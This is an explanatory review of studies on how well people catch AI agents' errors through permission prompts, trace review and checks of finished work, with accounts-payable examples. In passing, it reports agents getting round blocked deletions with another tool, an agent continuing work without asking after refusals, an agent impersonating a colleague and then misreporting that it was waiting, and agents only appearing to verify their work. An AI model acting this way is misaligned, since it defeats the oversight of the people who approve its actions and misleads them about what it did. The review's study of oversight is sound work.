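| Read private messages | 35.3% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 61.3% |
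| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 48.4% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 66.8% |

Of the people who decided on every action, 88% approved the call to the airport and only 21% approved the public post, though nobody had asked for either. They seem to have judged whether an action would help or hurt more than whether it belonged to the task. Whether the call was an error is debatable, and their catch rate would be 68% if it were excluded. But a third of them also let the assistant read their private messages or permanently delete a work record, which is harder to defend as helpful.

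### Rules that say "ask"

Standing rules are meant to spare people from deciding on every action. In Yan's study, 35 people chose one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Each rule let the assistant act automatically, required it to ask first or prohibited the action. The share of excess actions these people blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points).

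The reason is that 114 of their 140 rules were set to "ask", while 16 were set to "never" and 10 to "allow". The 35 people faced 245 excess actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and people approved 133 of them. So people had explicitly approved 90% of the 148 excess actions that took effect.

Both actions that touched private information went beyond the task, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without stopping any required action. Yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" for that category. They couldn't have known which actions would come up, and "never" rules in the other categories stopped 11 required actions. But people also departed from their own earlier views. Before the simulated day, Yan had asked them about similar cases. In 56 instances, a person received a prompt for the kind of action they had said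 the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of these.

The reason the rule-writers approved so much is less clear. Anyone who wrote "never" no longer saw a prompt, so the people who still did may have been the more permissive ones. This can't explain the whole difference, because even if every automatic block counts as a rejection, the rule-writers approved 133 of 245 excess actions (54%), compared with 40% among people who decided on everything. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, but the gap was slightly larger among those assigned at random. Perhaps people who have just set limits assume that whatever reaches them has already passed some kind of check, though the experiment didn't test this. Participants felt equally in control with or without the rules.

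Claude Code's users write very different rules, most of which allow actions. They have usually answered many prompts before writing them, whereas Yan's participants hadn't answered any. A company that sets an agent's rules in advance can make either mistake. The sample rule for Oracle's planning assistant leaves late orders for a person, which protects the company only if that person rejects the bad ones.

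### Habituation and the number of prompts

The two catch rates are 46 percentage points apart. An obvious explanation is that the testers saw more prompts. People respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence, which is called habituation. They don't have to decide to be careless to give the tenth identical-looking box less attention than the first. A developer who had once worried about permissions told Salerno and colleagues, "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring." In their survey, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, which may be an underestimate because people tend not to notice or admit it.

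The drop from 17% to 5% fits habituation well, but habituation explains little of the gap between the experiments. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions, before they had seen many prompts. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, so this early rate is the fairer comparison, and it is still more than 40 points lower than theirs.

The results from Yan's third group are another reason for doubt. For these 44 people, a model checked each action first. It let 8 of the required actions run and passed the other 10 actions, including all 7 excess ones, to the person. Although these people had just over half as many prompts to answer as those who decided on every action, they were no better at blocking excess actions, stopping 53.9% of them.

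Habits can also form before an experiment starts. Professional testers may have clicked through thousands of similar prompts in their jobs, while most of Yan's participants had probably never supervised an agent. Counting prompts within one session would miss that difference. Prior experience is a plausible explanation for part of the gap, but Anthropic doesn't report how much its testers had used coding agents before.

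### Rare errors are easier to miss

In Yan's simulated day, 7 of the 18 actions were wrong, whereas in Anthropic's study the only planted error could come after 50 or more ordinary prompts. Psychologists have shown many times that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, a pattern they call the prevalence effect.

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare, using pictures somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did. Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people look for tools among other objects in 1,400 pictures. Those who couldn't change an answer missed 10% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 19% when a tenth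 did and 31% when one in fifty did. The researchers had told everyone that tools would be rare and warned them against answering "no" automatically. Half the participants did the long block of rare targets first and half did it last. The order made no systematic difference, so tiredness alone can't explain the result.

Fleck and Mitroff also let half the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer. These participants missed 27% of the rarest tools before corrections and 10% after. Many of the misses were hasty key presses by people who noticed the tool a moment too late. Someone who clicks "allow" and then realises what they approved has made the same kind of mistake, but the agent may already have run the command.

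Much of the prevalence effect comes from a change in people's cut-off rather than in their discrimination. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one (a difference of 1.80 standard deviations), but their d′ didn't change reliably. A shift in this direction follows from the formula for the best cut-off, but it does harm when missing an error is far worse than rejecting a correct suggestion and the reviewer doesn't allow for that.

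Professional experience didn't reliably reduce the effect in these studies, some of which tested radiologists and airport security officers. Feedback after every answer made it larger, probably because people learned from it how rare the targets were. The effect reverses in some other tasks where people sort items into categories without feedback: they count more borderline cases as targets once clear ones become rare. Clerks who approve invoices seldom hear whether a decision was right, so the effect could be weaker in an accounts department than in many laboratory studies. Small studies also reported larger shifts than big ones, so the average of 1.80 is probably too high.

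For an approval step, how often each kind of error occurs may matter more than the overall error rate. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a phone game in which players inspect luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An accounts payable clerk who sees wrong quantities every day may remain good at catching them but still miss an invoice attached to the wrong plant's order, because that error occurs only twice a year.

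Adding reviewers doesn't always help, because a majority vote will miss any error that most of them overlook. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelled items for an AI system, and they too missed a larger share of the targets when targets were rarer. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced errors. But in one condition where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and combining more judgements didn't lower the miss rate.

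These experiments used pictures and labels rather than an agent's proposed actions, so they can only suggest how much rarity contributes here. The detection rate of Fleck and Mitroff's participants fell by 21 percentage points between the most common and the rarest targets, less than half of the gap between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers. A change of cut-off alone also doesn't fit how often the testers probably rejected harmless prompts. People with a d′ of 1.8, like Yan's participants, who caught only 13.6% of errors would reject about 0.2% of harmless prompts, whereas Claude Code's users reject about 3% of all their prompts. Unless the testers were far more accepting than ordinary users, they were also worse at telling dangerous commands from safe ones, or weren't reading many of the prompts.

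People also miss many errors when errors are common. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each about an agent's requests in email, cloud documents and purchasing. Half the requests were unsafe. The 20 people who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, still approved 55% of the unsafe ones, which neither the rarity of errors nor a long session can explain.

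### Commands without their effects

Hossain and colleagues give an example from accounting. A user tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and give the outside auditor only the totals. The agent copies individual invoice lines into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. Nothing in the approval prompt shows that the file contains the invoice lines the user wanted to withhold.

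When the prompt also gave the exact details of the action, such as the file and the recipient, people approved 43.3% of unsafe requests, down from 55%. Approval of safe requests barely changed, at 91.7% and 90%, so people became somewhat better at telling the two apart rather than just stricter. Each version had only 20 unpaid volunteers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Showing earlier steps as well lowered unsafe approvals further but slowed each decision.

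Coding agents' prompts can also leave out an action's effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports from 2024 to 2026 of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the cases. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, which is known as "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The collection contains only reports of trouble, so it doesn't measure how often prompts fail.

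In one of its examples, a user asks OpenAI's coding agent Codex to replace the word "hello" in a file. The prompt shows a small program that checks whether the file exists, replaces the word and then searches the file to confirm the change. The program changes only one word, but the user has to work this out from the code. One of the answers the user can choose also lets Codex use the same editing command later without asking.

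Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it means approving everything in that file. Another agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many systems, that character also stands for the user's home directory, and because the agent hadn't marked it as an ordinary name, the command deleted the home directory. Even an expert who read the whole command could approve it.

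Rejecting a command has a similar weakness, because the agent may achieve the same effect another way. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that use a different tool to delete a file when a safeguard blocks the first one. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several requests from Codex. Codex then stopped asking but carried on with the work, and the developer couldn't tell whether its new approach still respected those refusals. A catch rate counts refused prompts, so it may overstate how much harm the refusals prevent.

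Yan's prompts avoided most of these problems. "Post publicly that you're going traveling" describes the effect, and anyone can understand it in a few seconds. This probably helped, though neither study compared plain and technical wording for the same action. Wording should have mattered less in Anthropic's study, because the command was clearly dangerous and the testers were professionals, who could presumably recognise the danger once they read it. But people can take in a plain sentence at a glance, even when they are hardly paying attention.

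Business software usually describes its actions in plain words, but the description can leave out some of an action's effects. For example, a clerk can understand "Pay supplier €2,000 on 30 June" without learning which plant the cost will be charged to.

### Knowing the task and having time to check

Yan's participants knew the goals of the simulated day, so they could compare each action with what the assistant was supposed to do. Developers say they make the same comparison. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67.3% said they were less likely to grant a request that didn't match the task, and 63.6% said they looked more closely at unexpected requests.

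However, reviewers' knowledge of the task doesn't explain much of the gap between the two experiments. A clearly dangerous command is dangerous whatever the task, so Anthropic's testers needed to know less about the task than Yan's participants did. A wrong action can also look right because it fits the task well. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport because it fitted the trip so well.

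The two groups also had different jobs. Yan told participants to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant", and they had nothing else to do. Anthropic's testers had code to work on, and the prompts interrupted them. Developers describe a similar conflict between their work and the prompts. One told Salerno and colleagues that checking defeats the purpose of using an agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third found it "exhausting" to read and decide on each request, but did it anyway.

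The survey answers suggest that attention varies widely. Asked how they handle permission requests, with more than one answer allowed, 47.7% of people said they read them carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some look at only part of the request, with 31.8% checking which file it names and 25.2% focusing on the command or the title. Most (76.6%) said they take more care with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

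These answers are hard to reconcile with a catch rate of 13.6% for a clearly dangerous command. The respondents volunteered for a survey about permissions, so they may care more about the subject than most developers do, and people generally overestimate how carefully they read. Selective reading also fails when someone clicks "allow" out of habit, because a person must read at least part of a prompt to find out that it deserves a careful reading.

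A reviewer who skips most prompts would produce roughly the results that Anthropic found. A person who read 23% of the prompts, judged those as well as Yan's participants did, and approved the rest unread would catch 13.6% of the errors and reject a little over 1% of the harmless actions. Skipping also fits the low rate early in the session, the further decline later on, and the much greater scrutiny that Claude Code's users give to plans. It is a more convincing explanation than the number of prompts alone. The most direct test would be to measure how long testers looked at each prompt, which Anthropic didn't do. Rare errors would make the habit worse, since skipping a prompt would almost never have a visible consequence.

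An accounts payable clerk resembles both groups in some ways. Checking invoices is the clerk's job, as supervising was for Yan's participants, and the screen uses ordinary words. But the clerk may have to approve two hundred invoices in a day, few of them wrong, for a manager who notices late payments sooner than wrong ones. The errors are also much less obvious than a public post or a destructive command. So neither 13.6% nor 60% is a safe estimate of the share of errors the clerk would catch.

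## Checking finished work and long records of steps

A permission prompt covers one step, but a reviewer of finished work makes a single decision about everything the agent has done. In a batch of 140 draft invoices, a draft with a silent error looks like the correct ones, so to find it the reviewer has to suspect a particular problem, choose a check that could expose it, run the check and read the result correctly.

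For example, an invoice attached to the wrong plant's order is hard to catch. The clerk can't find the error by adding up the lines again or comparing the invoice with the order, because the right and wrong orders differ only in the plant. The clerk has to think of the other order, then compare the plant on the attached order with the delivery address on the goods receipt. A clerk who opens the receipt but checks only the quantity will still miss the error.

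### Where the checking breaks down

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, measured how well people check code written by an agent. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python programming skills each used a coding agent to write six short functions. The agent's code was correct in two of them, had a silent error in two and had an obvious error in two. Automatic checks caught the obvious errors but missed the silent ones, and the researchers had warned everyone that these checks covered only basic functionality. Before submitting a function, participants could read and change the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

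They fixed 28 of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers recorded an outcome, or 39%.

| How far the participant got | Silent errors |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but with no particular risk in mind | 23 |
| Tested a particular risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the error, but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the error, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
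| Fixed the error after a targeted check | 26 |
| Fixed the error in another way | 2 |

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the study required, which means few of the misses came from not checking at all. Two thirds of the misses (29 of 43) happened because the participant never tested a particular risk. Of the 40 who did test one, 35 produced evidence of the error, and 30 of those understood it. The hard part was deciding what to check, so a company that simply tells its reviewers to check more may get more checks of the wrong kind, such as running the supplied example again.

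At an approval step, the reviewer can reject a suggestion without being able to fix it. People in this study caught about 45% of the errors, counting the four they recognised but didn't fix.

### A refund that the program ignored

One of the six functions had to calculate each member's total from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's version treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them instead of subtracting them. A member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund should owe nothing, but this function would report $50.

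Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not reveal the problem. A participant who worries about cancellations could sensibly test one and still miss the problem, because the function handles cancellations correctly. To find it, the participant has to test a charge with an equal refund for the same member and notice that the total isn't zero.

This was the easiest of the six silent errors, and 9 of 12 people fixed it. In the hardest, a function meant to combine overlapping class times in the same room also merged classes that only touched, such as one ending at ten and another starting at ten. Only 1 of 12 people fixed that. The first error may have been easier because people could more easily think of a test for it. The task description mentions refunds, and most people know what a refund should do to a bill, whereas a shared boundary is easy to overlook.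 The invoice on the wrong plant's order is more like the touching classes, since nothing on the screen mentions a second order.

Catch rates ranged from 8% to 75% across the errors, so the overall 39% mostly reflects which errors the researchers chose. The results by skill are more useful, although the groups are small. The 6 beginners fixed 17% of their silent errors, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the 7 advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The difference by skill fits the pattern in the table, since someone who knows how such programs usually go wrong has a better idea of what to test.

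Some participants left the checking to the agent. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents that work through a computer's command line. The agents checked their own work in more than 99% of cases, and when a check signalled an error, it was right about 93% of the time. But many wrong results passed these checks, and the agents repaired only about half of the errors they detected. Because an agent's checks remove some of the errors it can find, the errors that reach the reviewer are more often ones it can't. Asking it to "check the code" again is unlikely to expose many of them. A specific request, such as testing a charge with an equal refund, is more promising because the reviewer has identified a possible error and knows what the result should be.

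### Confidence after a missed error

People who missed a silent error usually felt sure of their work. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the function met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first half of the session, average confidence was 4.30 when people fixed the error and 4.12 when they missed it. A company that sent only low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer would therefore have missed most of these errors.

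In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) found the same problem in a related task. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at that point in a program. The 86 Python programmers in the study judged 74% of correct assertions and 49% of incorrect ones accurately, and felt about equally confident in both kinds of judgement. If every error was calling a correct assertion incorrect or an incorrect one correct, their catch rate was 49%, their false rejection rate was 26%, and their d′ was about 0.6, lower than Karin's 0.8.

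It is understandable for reviewers to be highly confident after missing an error if all their checks passed and they didn't think of the risks those checks left out. One of Dissanayake's participants said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative. On average, they rated their checking 4.14 out of 5 when they had fixed the silent error and 3.49 when they had missed it. Sixteen people fixed one of their two silent errors and missed the other, and they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. But when one person gave a higher rating than another, it didn't mean they had checked more, so a manager could compare a reviewer's ratings only with that reviewer's own earlier ones. Reviewers would also have a reason to exaggerate if the ratings affected their appraisal.

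Review time is a poor measure of whether someone caught an error, even though software already records it. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on functions where they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but the difference includes time spent repairing the code. They also spent longer on the function with the touching classes than on the billing function (8.7 minutes on average, compared with 6.1), even though they did far worse on the classes. Typing activity is also a poor measure. People who fixed an error spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably separate success from failure.

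### After a visible failure

An obvious error might remind people that the agent can be wrong. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before the experiment, one person said that finding an AI had cited an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it".

In the experiment, people fixed 12 of 24 silent errors when the task just before had contained an obvious error. When a correctly completed task came between the obvious error and the silent one, they fixed 1 of 11. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure renews people's attention only briefly and that a single success may be enough to relax it again.

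The numbers fit this idea less well than they seem to. If attention had merely returned to normal, the catch rate should have fallen back to around 40%, roughly the rate before people met the obvious error in each half of the session, but it fell to 9%. The 11 cases come from only six people, and different functions came up at different points. Adjusting for each function's difficulty didn't remove the gap, but no adjustment can make up for having so few people. The gain straight after a failure, from about 40% to 50%, is also small enough to be chance.

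Even if catching an error does make a clerk check the next item more carefully, this would help little in a queue of invoices. If 5% of an agent's matches are wrong, the next match will be correct 19 times out of 20.

People improved over the session. After the first three functions, the researchers showed them which of their solutions were right, and the share of silent errors they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They checked no more often, but they recognised the error in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Practice may explain part of this improvement, because there was no comparison group without feedback. One participant also concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". That was true in the experiment, but most clerks would not stay that suspicious for long.

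### What a long trace contains

When the finished product looks fine, the reviewer can check the trace, which often contains evidence of an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs in which several agents worked together. The error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A language model labelled the runs, and all of them had failed, so these figures don't show how well a trace would help a person tell a good run from a bad one.

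In one case from their paper, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. Without looking Alex up, it changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of the 201 events in the log, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person were the only two that changed anything in the company's systems. A reviewer who skimmed the second half would miss both and conclude only that Alex was slow to answer.

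Most steps in an ordinary trace are irrelevant to checking the answer, too. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers labelled 96 runs by agents that browse the web. The average run had about 12 steps. Only 3 were needed to verify the answer, and a reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones. The rest were steps such as loading pages, scrolling and following dead ends.

Some parts of a trace are better evidence than others. A screenshot or a message returned by another program records what happened, whereas the agent's description of a step can be false. Some of these descriptions are also hard to interpret, even for people who study traces closely. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), annotators judged whether an agent had actually verified its work or had only appeared to, for example by repeating a step. Their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.29,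 where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Reviewers should therefore give little weight to an entry such as "verified the total" unless they can see what the agent checked the total against.

### Small errors in a browser agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a browser agent from Microsoft Research. Its screen shows the plan, every action with a description, summaries of groups of actions and a series of screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who were familiar with agents.

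In the first study, people ran three tasks at once, as they might at work. They and the agent failed 1 of 9 attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items in the basket when there were two, and the participant read the log and believed it.

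In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was using an estimate when it couldn't find the youth price, which happened in six runs. Three people noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. People who notice a problem also don't always check it. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and remarked that this "kinda defeats the point", but decided to trust it anyway.

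People found the trace long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary. In the second study, participants judged answers from finished runs using one summary at a time, with the full trace available beside it.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps in order | 39% | 92% |
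| Citation | A short written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% |
| Specification | The task's requirements, ticked or unticked, and the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% |

The specification did best on both kinds of answer, but the comparison is rough. Each summary had its own three tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have contained errors that were harder to spot, and the gap between 39% and 65% is only six judgements out of 23. Participants also spent longer on wrong answers with the specification (about nine minutes) than with the flowchart (about seven).

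### Why a reasonable process persuades

When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often gave the agent's process as their reason. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

Evidence helps a reviewer only if it would probably look different had something gone wrong, and a list of sensible steps looks much the same either way. To work out the aquarium savings, an agent should look up the ticket prices, add them up for the family, multiply by four visits and subtract the cost of the passes. It goes through these steps whether it has found the youth price or guessed it, so the process may well be reasonable even when the price is a guess. Language models write such lists easily, so even a failed run tends to come with a good one.

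Reviewing the process helped some participants find errors when a step was missing. One saw that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer on a travel site had children, as the task required. But this kind of review reveals mistakes in the method, not in how the agent carried it out, and a flowchart mainly shows the method. People may also be judging agents the way they judge colleagues. A colleague who can explain a sound method has usually understood the job, but an agent can produce the explanation without having done what it describes.

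Supporting evidence can mislead in a similar way. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing all the information they would have relied on themselves. A trace contains only the pages the agent opened, and the error may be that it didn't open another one. In the first study, most of the wrong tuna recipe lists came from runs where the agent hadn't scrolled down to the appetiser section. Participants praised the specification for including what the agent had failed to find and what it had assumed, neither of which appears in a list of completed steps.

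A clerk faces the same problem with an invoice. The record "Found the supplier, found an open order, compared quantity and price, all agree" lists the steps an agent should take, but it is also accurate for the run that picked the wrong plant's order. A line such as "Assumed the order for plant A; plant B has an identical open order" would give the clerk something to check, but the agent can write it only if it has found the second order.

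### A better display and the same number of errors

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. It linked each requirement and assumption to the matching text and screenshots, and marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. Half the answers were wrong.

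Overall accuracy was 73% with the original display and 77% with the new one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The source of this difference can be worked out from the paper's averages.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
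| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

People caught the same number of errors with both displays, but they caught them about 40 seconds faster with the new one, which is a real benefit if the difference holds up. Accuracy improved only because people made two fewer false rejections.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people who accepted a wrong answer felt noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so their confidence gave some indication of whether the answer was right. With the new display, both groups were about equally sure. However, each average for missed errors is based on only 11 judgements, and the plausible effects range from almost nothing to very large.

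The tick marks may be part of the reason. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met received a green tick. Participants looking for a problem could take the ticks as confirmation that there wasn't one. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also point out that participants could redo the task themselves in the browser, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Reviewers with less time would depend more on the display.

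Zhang and colleagues had a similar result with a different design. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages an answer depends on and reopens them as the agent saw them, with the same filters and search terms. Fourteen people each checked eight finished runs, half of which had ended in a wrong answer, and corrected the answer where necessary. When they reached the right answer, they took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with an ordinary display of the answer, its sources and the steps. They were right in 46 of 56 cases with HANSEL and 42 of 56 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Better displays seem to save time, but neither experiment gives good evidence that they help people catch more errors.

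### Taking part in the plan

Perhaps reviewers miss errors because they get involved only after the agent has made all its decisions. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving them earlier helps. Its 248 participants used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, including paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some could edit the agent's plan before it started, some could approve, correct or replace each action as the agent carried out the plan, and others could do both or neither.

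Each participant said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The study by He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a flawed one. On average, trust was calibrated in 50% or 51% of cases in all four groups, so taking part in planning made no difference. Someone who trusted every plan would also have scored 50%, because three of the six original plans were perfect and three were flawed.

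The participants who couldn't edit the plans distrusted about 13% of the flawed plans and about 13% of the perfect ones, so they showed almost no ability to tell them apart. This is partly due to the measure, because a plan's quality didn't always determine whether the agent succeeded. Working alone, the agent succeeded 78% of the time with one of the flawed plans and only 6% of the time with one of the perfect ones.

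One plan, however, was bound to fail because it put the user's two currency trades into one step. The agent could carry out only one action per step, as the tutorial had explained, so it always missed one of the trades. About 84% of the people who couldn't edit this plan trusted it. Editing helped a little. About 12% of the people who could edit the plan got both trades done, compared with none of those who couldn't.

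Editing also lowered the success rate for setting an alarm when the original plan was perfect, from 92% to 79%. Taking part in the execution was more useful, at least in planning a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Only 5% of people who couldn't step in succeeded, compared with 23% of those who could, though most of the people who could step in still ended up with a wrong result.

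He and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, and a newer agent would make fewer of these mistakes. The success rates are therefore more outdated than the finding about trust, since newer models write plans that are at least as plausible. With 248 participants, this is by far the largest of the experiments on checking an agent's longer work, and it should count for more than the studies with 12 or 16.

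### Following a spreadsheet agent step by step

The study closest to accounting reports more favourable results for user involvement. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces PISTA, an Excel agent that pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, the user sees the formula, the cells it uses and a short explanation, and can ask a question or change that step alone. If the change affects later steps, the agent redoes them and keeps the earlier version for comparison.

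Sixteen people, mostly graduate students and the rest finance professionals, each did one financial task with PISTA and one with the same agent without these features. They rated PISTA as more helpful, easier to follow and easier to control, and 12 of the 16 felt more ownership of the result. When the researchers asked them to explain what the agent had done, they covered more of the steps and the logic of the formulas after using PISTA. These explanations are better evidence than the ratings because the researchers scored what people could explain.

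The results for errors are much weaker. People completed 53% of the required parts of a task with PISTA and 50% without it. They found an average of 2.12 problems per session with PISTA and 1.75 without, but this count includes problems that the software pointed out. Nobody planted a known set of errors, so the share of errors that people caught is unknown, and the higher count could mean that there were more problems to find. Several participants said they had caught things they would otherwise have missed, which is plausible, but it is their impression and not a measured difference. One participant trusted PISTA more and therefore "didn't feel the need to be as thorough".

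Sabouri and colleagues found that people who followed the agent's steps understood the work better and felt more in control of it. They conclude that meaningful oversight requires people to take part in the agent's decisions as it makes them, and that better review of finished work is not enough. This conclusion is too strong because their evidence doesn't establish whether people also became better at finding errors, and the larger experiment by He and colleagues gives little reason to expect that they would. Taking part doesn't always make people feel more in control either, since participants in He's experiment became less confident when they took part and found the work more demanding.

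One practical advantage of involvement is that a person who spots an error early can correct it before later steps depend on it. In the invoice example, an agent that paused after choosing an order would show the clerk that choice by itself, and the clerk could question it more easily than in a batch of 140 finished drafts. The clerk would still have to wonder whether there was another order for 500 brackets. With 200 invoices a day, pausing at every match would also turn the review back into a long series of permission prompts.

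## What the reviewer knows and how much effort they make

A clerk won't wonder about a second order for 500 brackets unless she knows there might be one. She would know that both plants use the same bracket if she had bought parts for both, but probably not if she had joined last month. Programming skill made a similar difference in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, where advanced programmers fixed more than three times the share of silent errors that beginners fixed.

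A company that asks for an "experienced" reviewer may mean someone who knows the subject or someone who has used AI tools a lot, and it usually hopes for someone who will make an effort. These qualities don't always go together. An accountant with thirty years in the job may know nothing about an agent's typical mistakes, such as always choosing the oldest open order. A colleague who knows both the accounts and the agent may still approve the last forty invoices on a Friday without opening them.

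### Accountants and low confidence scores

The most relevant evidence from accounting is a study by Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and medium-sized firms, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. A company that makes AI accounting software supplied the transaction data.

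The software classifies transactions, records accruals and reconciles accounts, according to Choi and Xie's project description, *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*. Classifying a transaction means deciding which ledger account it belongs to. A card payment to a hotel, for example, could be travel, staff training or client entertainment. The software proposes an account. PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* reports that it also gives the classification a confidence score.

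Murray (2025) reports in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff* that experienced accountants were more likely to step in when the software gave a suggestion a low confidence score. Junior staff were more likely to accept the suggestion anyway, and their performance improved less. Choi and Xie, quoted in CFO Dive, add that less experienced accountants may also "under-utilize the AI's suggestions". Inexperience could therefore lead to both over-reliance and under-reliance.

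MIT Sloan mentions one possible reason, that experienced accountants are better at interpreting the scores. Another is that they know more accounting. A low score indicates that the proposed account may be wrong, but not which account is right. A junior who can't think of a better account may be sensible to accept the software's suggestion, and training in reading the scores would not help much. Letting the junior pass the case to someone who knows the client would be more useful.

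Changing more classifications also doesn't show that senior accountants catch more errors, because they may be changing more correct ones too. Their advantage is only relative. MIT Sloan quotes the researchers' concern that when the AI suggests diverging categories for uncertain transactions, accountants "tend to still follow AI's suggestions".

Experienced accountants also gave the software different work than less experienced ones did. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), an economist's blog post that quotes the paper at length, reports that each additional standard deviation of accounting experience was associated with 6% more use of AI for categorising transactions and 3% less for accruals. Accruals are often estimates, with no bill to check them against. Experienced accountants avoid some hard reviews by not asking for a suggestion, but they can't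 do this if their company switches on an accruals agent for all its staff.

### More detailed books and an earlier close

In the survey, 62% of the accountants said they were concerned about errors made by AI. Choi and Xie nevertheless report that the quality of financial reporting improved on two measures. Firms using the AI spread their transactions over 12% more accounts, which makes the books more detailed. They also closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, about two weeks after the end of the month instead of about three.

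Neither the level of detail in the books nor how early they close measures their accuracy. If the software divides payroll into salaries, bonuses and benefits but puts some bonuses under benefits, the books become more detailed and less accurate. An earlier close is useful to managers, but books also close earlier when people check less.

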